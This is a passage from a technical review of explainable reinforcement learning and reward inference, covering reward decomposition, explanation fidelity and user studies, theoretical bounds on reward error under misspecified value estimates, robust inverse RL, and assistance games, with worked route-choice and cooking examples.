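Reward decomposition gives a similar breakdown for trained critics. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with a separate output, or head, for each component of the reward. The agent acts on the sum of the heads, and a bar chart shows the user each head's prediction for each action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two refinements. A reward difference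 explanation shows the gap between two actions on each component. A minimal sufficient explanation reduces this to the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages. In the dispatcher example, the 50 points from location 1 alone outweigh the 45 from location 2. With the misallocated contributions of 40 and 21, the explanation would need both location 1 and location 3.

A large bar can mean that the agent gives something a large reward weight or that it expects a lot of it. In Septon and colleagues' Pacman game, one agent gave all the components the same weight but went mostly for ordinary pills, because the maze contains so many of them.

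Training can add another error if each head is trained as if the agent will take the best next action for that head's own component. The heads may then be predicting the results of different actions. Suppose one road from the next junction takes 6 minutes with an expected harm of 4, and another takes 10 minutes with no harm. With a penalty of one point per minute and per unit of harm, both roads are worth −10. The time head would predict −6 and the harm head 0, for a total of −6, which is higher than the value of either road.

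In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues keep the agent unchanged and train a separate network for each source of reward. When a user proposes another action, the system simulates both paths and compares the influence of each source along them. A typical explanation is that going up would bring the agent closer to some stairs it might fall down. The networks learn from the absolute size of the rewards and assume that the agent will next take the action with the most influence, which for a hazard means heading toward it. The influence of a hazard therefore measures how close it is, and can be high even if the agent would almost never fall.

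Simulated outcomes are a useful check on value estimates. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, show side-by-side videos of what happens after the agent's chosen action and after its second choice. The videos come from the simulator, so a viewer can see a crash that the critic failed to predict. But the system uses the critic's values to choose which moments to show, so it may skip the ones the critic misjudges.

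Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, apply the idea to inferred rewards. They show two short courses of action from the same starting point, with the average reward that the learned function gives each. Calculating these averages doesn't involve forecasting what comes later, so value error doesn't affect them directly, although it may have affected the reward function during learning. The researchers tested the explanations on a neural network standing in for a person. Its predictions of the reward for new examples had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true output. The learned reward function was noisy and often gave different rewards to similar situations.

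### Faithful to the critic or true of the world

An explanation is faithful, or has high fidelity, if it accurately reflects the system it explains. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common test, in which researchers remove the states or inputs that an explanation identifies as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. *xSRL* (2024) compares the action values in its explanations with the agent's estimates. Septon and colleagues argue that reward decomposition is faithful by construction, because the agent chooses its actions using the same numbers that the explanation shows.

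A faithful explanation of an agent's estimates doesn't show that the estimates are right. Suppose a critic estimates the risk of an accident at 1% when it is really 2%. An explanation that reports 1% is faithful, but a user who relies on it will underestimate the risk by half. Checking the critic requires a different experiment, such as running many simulations after each action and counting accidents. If the simulator is also wrong, the error will show up only in real outcomes.

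An inferred preference is a claim about the user, so it must also be true of the user. The dispatcher's message could accurately reflect correct values and still be wrong about the user's priorities, if the user disagreed only because they expected a different fault.

Fidelity can also vary within one explanation. For one agent in *xSRL*, the explanation's estimates had a normalized error of 25.6% for task reward but 62.8% for risk. Alabdulkarim and colleagues measured fidelity by using their influence networks to predict the agent's next action. The predictions were right 72–76% of the time, and more than 90% of the time where the influences were strongest. They expect more error in states that the agent rarely visited during training. This matters for "why not" questions, because the alternative the user asks about often leads to such states.

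Developers also have to choose a measure of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that three criteria can rank the same explanations differently.

### What users learn from these explanations

Users often can't tell an agent's goal from its value estimates. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pacman agents to pursue four different goals and asked 100 people to identify the goal from an explanation. With a summary of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, people were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Most of this improvement came from an agent that was trying to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards. With videos of the agent in similar situations, people were right 53.0% of the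 time.

The participants were poor judges of their own understanding. With the reward summaries, those who felt confident in an answer were right 36.9% of the time, compared with 32.6% for those who felt neutral. Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not track their accuracy either.

Explanations that translate the numbers into familiar terms may work better. Alabdulkarim and colleagues asked 81 people to predict an agent's route in a simple grid. Among those who had seen explanations about nearby goals and hazards, 85.7% got both test questions right, compared with 66.7% of those who saw average Q-values and 55.0% of those who saw no explanation. The first group's advantage was statistically significant only over the group that saw no explanation.

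Combining expected rewards with simulated outcomes also helped. In Amitai and colleagues' main study, 115 people judged which of two things a driving agent cared about more. They were right 45% of the time with reward bars, 42% with outcome videos and 64% with both. A second study with 49 people gave similar results, but 53% of the participants ranked the combination last. In Septon and colleagues' two studies, reward bars improved people's judgments of the agents' priorities, but people who saw the bars were no more satisfied or confident than those who saw video summaries.

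Another study suggests that watching an agent only where it does well can mislead people about how it will behave elsewhere. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) asked people which of three videos showed how an agent behaved after starting in an unfamiliar room. People who had watched it only in its usual surroundings, where it did well, were right 4% of the time. Those who had seen it start from a wider range of places were right 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance. Each group had only ten people.

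In all these experiments, the correct answer was a fact about the agent, so they don't show whether people would notice that its value estimates were wrong or that it had misunderstood their priorities. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studied agents that reason with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, found that contrastive explanations increased people's trust and their ratings of their own understanding. But a convincing message about the wrong location could do the same, so greater trust isn't evidence that people would notice these errors.

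An assistant could instead tell the user what it is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested this with 12 people teaching a robot arm to carry a mug. When the robot named a feature it was uncertain about, such as the distance to a laptop, the demonstrations people then gave improved the inferred reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra demonstrations without guidance made it slightly worse, by 0.018, and watching the robot's current behavior first didn't help. The study was designed so that the robot always named the right feature, so it doesn't show what happens when the robot names the wrong one.

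Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, extended this to choices between two robot movements that differ in the uncertain feature. Telling people what to focus on and using a prior that concentrated on the uncertain features each improved the inferred reward, and combining them improved it further. Both options are complete movements with known features, so the robot can interpret the answer without estimating any future value. A dispatcher could similarly ask the user to compare two finished schedules, one with a late repair at location 1 and the other with one at location 2.

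## What theory says about how far the inferred reward can be off

The first-order formula gives the shift in the inferred weights when we know the error in the AI's value estimates. Usually we know, at best, how large that error could be, so a bound on the resulting error in the inferred reward would be more useful. Most theorems that give such bounds are about wrong models of the person, but they also apply to errors in the AI's value estimates.

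Maximum likelihood uses only the probabilities that the learner's model gives to the recorded choices, so the result is the same whatever made those probabilities wrong. Hong and colleagues have in mind a biased person and a learner with correct values, but their general theorems also apply if the person's Q is right and the learner's contains a planner's errors. The theorems depend on the distance between the person's policy π*, which produced the data, and the policy π̃ that the learner assumes.

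This distance is the KL divergence, the average of log(π*/π̃) over the person's choices, which is zero only if the two policies are identical. In the route example, a driver with w = 2.5 takes the safe route 73% of the time, while the planner that counts half the harm predicts 18% at the same weight, so the KL divergence is about 0.72.

### A tiny mismatch can be enough

The first theorem covers any problem with continuous actions, such as steering angles, and any data set and learner's model. There is always a possible person whose policy is as close to the model as we like and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The theorem gives half the squared width of the parameter range as a lower bound on the squared error. That bound is too high, because an estimate in the middle of the range is never off by more than half the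 width, so the bound can be at most a quarter of the squared width in general. Even with this correction, the error is about as large as the range allows.

The proof starts from the learner's model and takes a distant reward as the true one. Under that reward, it adds a very narrow spike of probability density around each recorded action. The spikes contain almost no probability, so the modified policy stays close to the original. But the likelihood depends on the density at the recorded actions, where the spikes are tall. The learner, whose model has no spikes, infers a different reward.

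Hong and colleagues consider this construction unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks would have to occur at exactly the actions in the data. It also fails when there are only a few options, such as two routes, because a spike on one option would contain a lot of probability. Nobody chooses a planner's errors to distort the inferred reward as much as possible, but the errors tend to be largest for options that the person chose and the planner ranked low.

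### When the error stays in proportion

The second theorem needs both policies to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters θ. This means that the log probability of each action, as a function of θ, curves downward by at least some amount c > 0 everywhere. The inferred parameters θ̃ then satisfy

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

where θ* is the true reward and the KL divergence is taken at θ* and averaged over the states the person visits. With unlimited data, a short argument gives the same bound and needs the curvature only in the learner's model:

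1. The learner picks the θ that minimizes the average of −log π̃ over the person's choices.
2. This average equals the KL divergence from π* to π̃ at θ, plus a constant that reflects the person's own randomness.
3. KL divergence can't be negative, so moving from θ* to θ̃ lowers the average by at most the KL divergence at θ*.
4. Because of the curvature, the average at θ* is at least (c/2) × ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² above its minimum.
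5. Therefore (c/2) × ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² is at most the KL divergence at θ*.

To apply this to value error, suppose that the person chooses in proportion to exp(βQ) and the learner uses Q + e, where e is never larger than ε in either direction. Then

KL(π* ‖ π̃) = log E[exp(βe)] − β × E[e]

with both averages taken over the person's choices. A standard result, Hoeffding's lemma, limits an expression like this to r²/8 if βe stays within an interval of width r. Here r = 2βε, so the KL divergence is at most β²ε²/2, and the squared error in the reward is at most β²ε²/c. An error shared by all the options in a state cancels, so ε only has to be half the difference between the largest and smallest errors there.

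In the route example, the planner overrates the short route by 2.5 at the true weight and gets the safe route right, so ε = 1.25. The KL divergence is therefore at most 0.78, close to the actual 0.72. Between the true weight of 2.5 and the inferred weight of 5, the curvature is at least 0.149. The squared error is then at most 1.25²/0.149 ≈ 10.5, so the inferred weight can be off by at most 3.2, compared with an actual error of 2.5.

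### When the bound becomes useless

If the learner's values are linear in the weights, c is β² times the smallest eigenvalue of Var(φ), the variance of the value features across the options. With two options and one weight, this is β² × p(1 − p) × d², where p is the predicted probability of picking one of the options and d is the difference in the feature between them. If d is a tenth as large, c is a hundred times smaller and the limit on the weight error is ten times larger.

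Predictable choices also make c small. The value of 0.149 above applies only to weights between 2.5 and 5, and we wouldn't normally know that range in advance. If the system considers every weight from 0 to 10, c falls to 0.0025, because at w = 10 the planner gives the safe route a probability close to 1. The limit on the weight error is then 25, which is larger than the whole range.

With several weights, c is small if two features rise and fall together. If the longer roads are always the safer ones, choices give little information about how the driver trades length against safety, and a small value error can change both weights a lot.

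Hong and colleagues require the condition to hold in every state, which is stricter than necessary. At a junction where all the roads carry the same harm, the choice between them gives no information about w, so c would be zero. Averaging the curvature over states, as in the argument above, avoids this problem.

A more serious problem is that the best plan can change with the reward. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is worth max(θ, 10 − θ), so it is the best action only when θ is below 4 or above 6. With β = 1, someone who goes up 88% of the time could have θ = 2 or θ = 8. The AI would have to use the person's other choices to tell which, and a small error in its value estimates for those choices could move its estimate of θ from one to the other.

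They also derive bounds for particular mistakes. If either the person or the planner has the wrong transition probabilities, the KL divergence is at most 2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)² × Δ, where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward and Δ is the largest total difference in transition probabilities for any state and action. Their version assumes the person is mistaken, but Δ is the same if the planner is. With 4 actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.95, the factor is 3,200, so even Δ = 0.001 allows a KL divergence of 3.2. Hoeffding's lemma gives a much tighter bound for small errors. Their proof limits the error in Q to 400 × Δ = 0.4, so with β = 1 the KL divergence is at most 0.08.

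### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on three small gridworlds. An agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a more dangerous path to a goal worth 3, and the learner had to infer the goal's value. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated this risk or undervalued later rewards. The researchers computed the demonstrators' behavior exactly, so sampling noise did not affect the results.

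In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence. The size of the demonstrator's mistake was a less reliable guide to this error. The same mistake about the risk caused a larger reward error in one grid than in the others, where it also changed behavior less.

They then had the learner infer the landing pad's location in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. One set of demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft. Another set had not finished training. This second set is the closest test of a poor critic, because the training algorithm, soft actor-critic, improves a policy using a critic's values, and early in training the critic is still inaccurate. Small divergences again occurred with small reward errors.

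This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the demonstrator was undertrained and the learner's model was not. If the learner's model were the undertrained one instead, c would be the curvature of that model. That curvature would be small if the model had not yet learned to respond much to the pad's location, and the same divergence could then cause a much larger error.

The last experiment used recordings of 10 people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner models that ranged from near-optimal play to this policy, and the inferred location became more accurate as the models got closer to the policy. Every step in this series moved directly toward the true policy. Improving a real planner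 is harder, because an upgrade may fix the values in some states and not in others. All of the experiments inferred a single number, so none tested what happens when features rise and fall together.

### The case that inference is fragile

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It treats a model of behavior as a function that turns any reward into a policy. The person follows one such function, g, and the learner assumes another, f. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward for which f produces the observed behavior. The paper calls f robust to g if this reward is always equivalent to the true one. Robustness also requires that the learner would find an equivalent reward if the person did follow f, and that g never produces behavior that is impossible under f.

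Two rewards are weakly equivalent if they have the same optimal policies, and strongly equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice always gets the optimal policies right if the person takes every action with some probability and the best actions most often. But it gets the full ranking right only if its only mistake is the value of β. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behavior is not robust to any mistake. Neither learner is robust to wrong transition probabilities or a wrong discount factor, even in the weak sense.

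The result about optimal policies also applies to some flawed planners. The learner still infers a reward with the right optimal policies if the planner's errors never change which action ranks first, whatever the reward, and its model can produce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The planner that counts half the harm fails the first condition. For a driver with w = 3, the short route is worth −12 and the safe one −10, but the planner rates the short route at −9 and ranks it first.

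An exact match is a demanding standard, so the 2024 paper by Skalse and Abate uses a distance between rewards, called STARC. STARC removes the parts of each reward that can't affect how policies rank, scales what is left to the same length, and measures how far apart the results are. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5, meaning they are roughly unrelated. If the distance is small, optimizing one reward instead of the other loses at most a small share of the difference between the best and worst policies.

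A Boltzmann learner is then robust within a distance of ε only if the person always behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. The planner that misjudged ice but not the dangerous crossing does not meet this condition, because no single weight explains both kinds of trip.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes much the same condition, that one nearby reward explains the demonstrator's behavior under every set of dynamics. That assumption covers a demonstrator who is more or less random than the learner assumes. The bound on how far such a demonstrator falls short of the best behavior grows with the square of the mismatch, so doubling the mismatch from 10% to 20% quadruples the bound.

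Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model of behavior, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to arbitrary small changes in the observed policy. Someone with very weak preferences chooses almost at random, and so does someone with the opposite, equally weak preferences. A tiny change in behavior can therefore make one look like the other. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of parts that don't affect behavior.

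The most surprising theorem is that if the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor (γ), the inferred reward can be at a STARC distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.95, and a person can go to a destination directly or through a stopover. Add 950 to the reward for reaching the stopover and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it one step later. The two changes cancel for the learner, since 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, so it can't tell the old reward from the new one. But if the person's γ is actually 0.96, the changes make the stopover 10 points worse.

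The same happens with transition probabilities when a reward can depend on where a move ends up. Suppose that on a slippery floor, an attempt to go right leads straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 3 points for moving straight right and nothing for a diagonal. Another subtracts 3 points for moving straight right and gives 3 for either diagonal. Both average 1 point per attempt, so a learner that assumes the floor is slippery can't distinguish them. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight, the first reward encourages going right and the second discourages it.

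### Why the verdicts differ

The two groups disagree partly because they measure distance differently. Suppose a driver chooses between two equally fast roads and values the scenery on one of them at 0.04 minutes. With β = 1, the driver takes the scenic road 51% of the time. If the planner overrates that road by 0.08 minutes, the inferred value of the scenery is −0.04. The error is only 0.08 by the measure that Hong and colleagues use, but it is 1, the maximum, by STARC, because the ranking of the roads has reversed. An assistant that acts on the inferred reward always picks the wrong road and so loses the whole benefit of choosing correctly, which is only 0.04 minutes per trip.

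The error in the weights can also be large when the STARC distance is zero. For example, a critic that halves every value gap makes a learner infer weights twice as large as the true ones. This doesn't affect the STARC distance, because doubling a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies.

Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. Skalse and Abate also criticize the log-concavity condition as opaque and mostly unexamined. Their theorems describe the worst case over a very large set of rewards, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough for a model to count as not robust, however rare such pairs are. They acknowledge that a smaller set could exclude some of these pairs, provided it still contains the true reward.

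This restriction matters a lot in practice because a neural network that assigns a reward to every transition can add 950 points at one stop and take 1,000 away at the next, which a system that infers weights on minutes and harm can't do. The bound by Hong and colleagues is therefore a reasonable guide when there are a few known features and the options differ clearly in each. The warnings by Skalse and Abate are more relevant to flexible reward networks, especially if developers plan to use the reward in an environment with different dynamics.

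### Behavior can't separate a planner from a reward

These theorems all assume that the learner has already settled on a model of how people choose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether it could learn that model from behavior too. They prove that any reward fits any behavior, because the model can include a decision procedure that ignores the reward. They also argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because it favors the wrong explanations.

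Here, an explanation is simpler if a shorter program can produce it. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's behavior, so none can be much simpler than that behavior. But some useless explanations are almost as simple as the behavior. The person might care about nothing and just behave this way, or might be a perfect short-term optimizer who gets a reward for doing exactly what they do. In another explanation, the reward is reversed and the person tries to minimize it. Any sensible explanation has a counterpart with the opposite preferences that is about equally simple.

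A sensible explanation also has to specify the person's biases in detail, so it is probably more complex than the useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim informally but don't prove it, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards and decision procedures are plausible. People presumably share such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

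More data helps with other kinds of ambiguity but doesn't solve this problem. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that a reward can transfer to new environments without being fully identified, if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent. But someone who ignores the reward could ignore it in every environment. Finite-sample guarantees don't help either. The bounds in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* assume that people choose according to the softmax model. If they don't, the method still produces a well-defined reward, but it may not be theirs.

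An unknown error in the machine's planner adds another explanation for the same choices. If the driver takes the safe route 73% of the time, the driver's weight w multiplied by the harm the driver expects is 5. This fits a driver with w = 2.5 who expects a harm of 2, but also one with w = 1.25 who expects a harm of 4. The machine infers w by dividing 5 by its own estimate of the harm. If it infers w = 2.5, that could be because its error matches the driver's.

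The machine's error is easier to isolate, however, because developers can test a planner directly by comparing its estimate with accident records or with an exact solution to a smaller problem. They can't run the driver's decision procedure on every possible reward, so they need other evidence, such as the driver's own answers or the tasks with known rewards in *Supervised Reward Inference*. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) instead examines which actions remain possible for AI agents whose model of the world is only partly identifiable.

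### Preparing for the worst case

If developers can't identify the error, they can try to limit its consequences. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner whose environment has different transition probabilities from the demonstrator's. They compare it with a learner that gets demonstrations from its own environment. The difference in total discounted reward is at most

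γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × d

where d is the largest total difference in the transition probabilities for any state and action. They show that the bound is tight, meaning that the loss can be this large. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another gives d = 0.02 and a possible loss of 7.6, when the best possible total is 20. They point out that the bound also applies to a learner that first builds a simulator of the demonstrator's environment, so it indicates how accurate the simulator has to be.

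Their robust method trains a policy to match the demonstrator's visits to each state under the worst transition probabilities within a set distance d of the learner's own. In practice, the learner plays against an opponent that takes over a fraction 1 − α of its moves. Setting α = 0.9 protects against differences of up to d = 0.2. In experiments on small and continuous problems, the robust method performed more stably than the standard one when the dynamics didn't match.

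A cautious planner can bias the preferences it infers. If it assumes a harm of 3 to be safe, it infers w = 5/3 ≈ 1.7 for the driver whose true weight is 2.5. The driver seems less careful because the planner's harm estimate already includes extra caution. The set of transition probabilities also doesn't cover every value error. A planner with a perfect model of the roads can still undervalue a route because it ran too few simulations.

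In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) keep every reward that fits the evidence and choose the output with the smallest worst-case loss. The evidence can include demonstrations that fall short of the best behavior by up to a chosen amount. The loss depends on what the reward will be used for, such as planning a route or judging how strongly someone prefers one option over another. Their algorithm handles comparisons between two policies, and they illustrate it with a proof-of-concept experiment.

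Suppose the developers know only that the harm on the icy road is between 1 and 3, and that the driver expects the correct harm. The weight could then be anywhere from 1.7 to 5. The assistant has to plan the trip in the other town, where the short route takes 6 minutes with a known harm of 2 and the safe route takes 15 minutes:

| Route | Value if w = 1.7 | Value if w = 2.5 | Value if w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
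| Short | −9.3 | −11 | −16 |
| Safe | −15 | −15 | −15 |

An assistant that maximizes the worst-case value takes the safe route, because its worst case of −15 is better than the short route's −16. For the actual driver, with w = 2.5, the safe route is worse by the equivalent of 4 minutes. For planning, Lazzati and Metelli instead measure loss by regret, which is how much worse the chosen route is than the best one. The short route has a regret of at most 1 and the safe route up to 5.7, so an assistant using their approach takes the short route. If the aim is to report the driver's weight, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the middle of the range, about 3.3, which is off by at most 1.7.

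They warn that even the best choice can have an unacceptable worst case. The developers then need more evidence or must accept a weaker guarantee. For example, if the harm on the icy road could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5, the driver's weight could be anywhere from 1 to 10. The short route's regret could reach 11 and the safe route's 7. The assistant would therefore take the safe route after all, leaving the actual driver 4 minutes worse off.

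More recent work faces the same trade-off. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) uses a pretrained model that can carry out many tasks, and infers which task best matches the demonstrations under the least favorable transition probabilities within a set distance. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), which is about ordinary reinforcement learning, explains that computing the exact worst case takes a lot of computation. Many methods therefore approximate it, and give up some performance under the expected dynamics in return for conservative guarantees. Training against an opponent is an alternative, but the paper notes that it is often unstable and may protect only against a narrow range of changes.

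## Errors in assistants that act while they infer

The inference methods described so far start from choices that a person has already made, but when an assistant helps with a task while still learning what the person wants, its own actions affect what the person does next. Researchers model this as an assistance game. The person and the assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, r(s, u, a; θ), where s is the state of the environment, u is the person's action and a is the assistant's. Only the person knows the reward parameters θ, which can be a set of weights or a complete description of a goal.

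*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a person and a robot cooking together. The person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup but can't tell the robot which, and they both get a reward of 1 only if they make the meal the person wants.

If the person follows a fixed policy π(u | s, θ), the assistant's problem is a POMDP in which θ is the hidden part of the state and the person's actions are the observations. After each action, the assistant updates its belief about θ as in Bayesian IRL, with π as the likelihood. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this setup gives an assistant a reason to resolve its uncertainty about the goal. It also removes the incentive to deceive, because the reward depends on the person's real goal and not on their approval. In practice,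 though, the assistant acts on its estimates of that reward, which can be wrong.

### How an error feeds back

An error in the assistant's value estimates can change how it acts. The person then reacts to that action, and the assistant interprets the reaction using the same faulty estimates.

Suppose an assistant drives someone to work, using the planner that counts half the harm on the icy short route. The passenger is either hurried (w = 1) or cautious (w = 3), and can take over and switch to the safe route at a cost of one extra minute:

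| Passenger | Stay on short route (true value) | Stay on short route (planner's estimate) | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | −8 | −7 | −11 |
| Cautious | −12 | −9 | −11 |

Taking the safe route from the start is worth −10 to either passenger. If the passenger is in fact cautious, β = 1 and the assistant starts out undecided between the two types, the following happens:

1. The planner rates the short route above −10 for both types, so the assistant takes it.
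2. The passenger takes over, which a cautious person does 73% of the time.
3. The assistant expected this from 12% of cautious passengers and 2% of hurried ones. Its probability that the passenger is cautious rises to 87%.
4. On the next trip it takes the short route again, because it still thinks a cautious passenger would prefer it.

The passenger has to keep correcting an assistant that has already reached the right conclusion about them.

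If the assistant considers every possible weight, it eventually changes its behavior. The takeovers push its estimate toward w = 6, twice the true value, and once the estimate passes 4, the assistant starts taking the safe route. The passenger then leaves it alone 95% of the time. The planner predicts the same rate for someone with w = 6, so the passenger's behavior on this trip doesn't reveal that the estimate is wrong.

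Value errors can also reduce how much evidence the assistant collects. POMCP never took the informative detour in Pokharel's hallway problem, and an assistant with the same flaw would rarely stop to ask or look. *Towards Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants Through Online POMDP Planning* (Saborío and Hertzberg, 2024) describes a robot that restocks parts for a factory worker. The robot may receive no reward for bringing the right part until the worker finishes assembling an object several steps later. Many things can happen in between, so the value of bringing the part is hard to estimate.

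### The person's values inside the assistant's plan

The person may not follow a fixed policy, because their best action depends on how the assistant will respond. In an earlier method, the planner therefore chose a complete decision rule for the person, with one action for every possible θ. If θ is one of four recipes and the person and the robot each have four actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 such rules. Combined with the robot's four actions, that gives the planner 1,024 options at every step.

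Malik and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that the person knows θ. When the planner evaluates a plan for the robot, it already knows how the robot would respond to each human action, so it can compute the person's action values directly:

Q_H(s, u) = Σ p(s′ | s, u, a) × V(s′)

V(s) = r(s) + γ × Σ π(u | Q_H) × Q_H(s, u)

Here s includes θ, the first sum runs over next states, and the second runs over human actions. V(s′) is the value of continuing with the robot's planned response to u. The planner now chooses only among the robot's four actions. In a version with two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the time to find an exact solution from 394.5 seconds to 0.11 seconds.

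The method works for any π that depends on the person's action values, including the Boltzmann model, so the person doesn't have to be perfectly rational. But an error in V then affects both the robot's choice of plan and, through π, its interpretation of what the person does.

The correct interpretation of a person's action can depend heavily on the robot's own future behavior. Bread goes into both the sandwich and the soup, so adding bread tells the robot little about which one the person wants. In the optimal solution, someone who wants soup adds tomatoes, and someone who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting would waste a turn if the person were cooking alone, and it is worthwhile here only because the robot will infer that the person wants a sandwich. A planner that misjudged the robot's later responses could therefore also misread the waiting.

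Malik and colleagues tested robots with wrong models of the person in a cooking task with three ingredients and four recipes. When the simulated person deliberately signaled which meal they wanted, the pair made the right one more than 90% of the time, even if the person chose with Boltzmann noise. These figures are averages over robots trained to expect a rational or a noisy person. When the person acted as if cooking alone, success fell to about 70% for a rational person and 40% for a noisy one. So people who deliberately teach can compensate for some mistakes in the robot's model of them. However, the experiment did not vary the accuracy of the robot's values.

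### When search statistics become a model of the person

For larger problems, Malik and colleagues adapted POMCP. At each point in the search tree, their planner stores a running estimate of the value of every human action under every possible θ. It chooses the simulated person's actions using these estimates plus an exploration bonus, as POMCP does for the robot. Like POMCP's, their convergence proof doesn't bound the error after a short search.

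*Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) introduced TICC-MCP, a planner that uses the same rule for a robot that also doesn't know what the person can do. Each simulation starts by sampling a goal and the person's abilities from the current belief, then simulates whether each action succeeds. Both agents act at random beyond the search tree.

The exploration bonus makes the search try neglected actions, but here it also becomes part of the robot's model of the person. After a real human action, the robot, like POMCP, keeps only the simulated states in which the person did the same thing. If the simulated person took that action only because the search was exploring, the robot still counts that simulation as evidence.

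Suppose adding tomatoes is worth 0.9 and adding bread 0.5 to someone who wants soup, with the values reversed for someone who wants a sandwich. The exploration constant is 1, and the simulated person always takes the action with the higher score, including the bonus. After 100 simulations for each goal, the simulated person who wants soup has added bread about 12 times. If the real person then adds bread, the robot still gives soup a probability of about 12%. With 10,000 simulations for each goal, the probability would be about 0.5%. The robot assumes the person is more reliable the longer it searches, although the person hasn't changed.

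The search also divides its simulations among the possible goals. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues used ten possible shopping lists, five types of item and up to 50,000 simulations. Each agent could pick an item or do nothing, so it had at least six options. An even split would leave 5,000 simulations per list, at most 139 for each pair of robot and human actions, and about 4 for each pair at the next step. Since the search samples goals from its belief, a list with a probability of 1% would get about 500 simulations. If the person wants that list, the robot has its least accurate model of them when its belief most needs correcting.

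Modeling people's abilities corrects one kind of value error. In a study with a real robot, participants could not pick up a bottle of cleaning agent. A robot that assumes they can will overestimate how much they would gain by trying, and when they don't try, it may conclude that the bottle isn't on their list. Among the 24 people analyzed, those working with TICC-MCP earned significantly more reward over the last three of five rounds than those working with standard POMCP. TICC-MCP also rewarded the robot for teaching people about the robot's limitations, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from better inference. In simulations, TICC-MCP kept its advantage across search sizes from 5,000 to 50,000.

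### Physical corrections

People also correct robots by pushing them. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues treat a push as evidence about θ, which here is a set of weights on features such as the height of a coffee cup above a table. If the robot applies force a and the person adds force u, the model is

P(u | s, a; θ) ∝ exp(Q(s, a + u; θ))

A robot arm can't compute these values for every θ and every possible push while someone is holding it, so Losey and colleagues make several approximations. For planning, the robot assumes that it will know θ after the next step, which means it never acts just to learn more. It keeps a single best estimate of θ instead of a full belief. It also replaces Q with a comparison of two complete paths. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push, treats the result as the path the person wanted, and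 updates the weights:

new θ = old θ + α × (features of bent path − features of planned path)

where α sets the size of the update. This no longer requires an estimate of Q, but the bent path is itself a guess that depends on the robot's current plan. If that plan is poor, the guess about what the person wanted may be poor too.

The approximations increased regret only slightly in a simulation with one unknown weight. The normalized regret, which measures how far the robot fell short of the desired behavior, was 0.62 with the approximations and 0.55 with a slower method that kept a full belief and used action values. The slower method also assumed that θ would become known after one step, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of that assumption.

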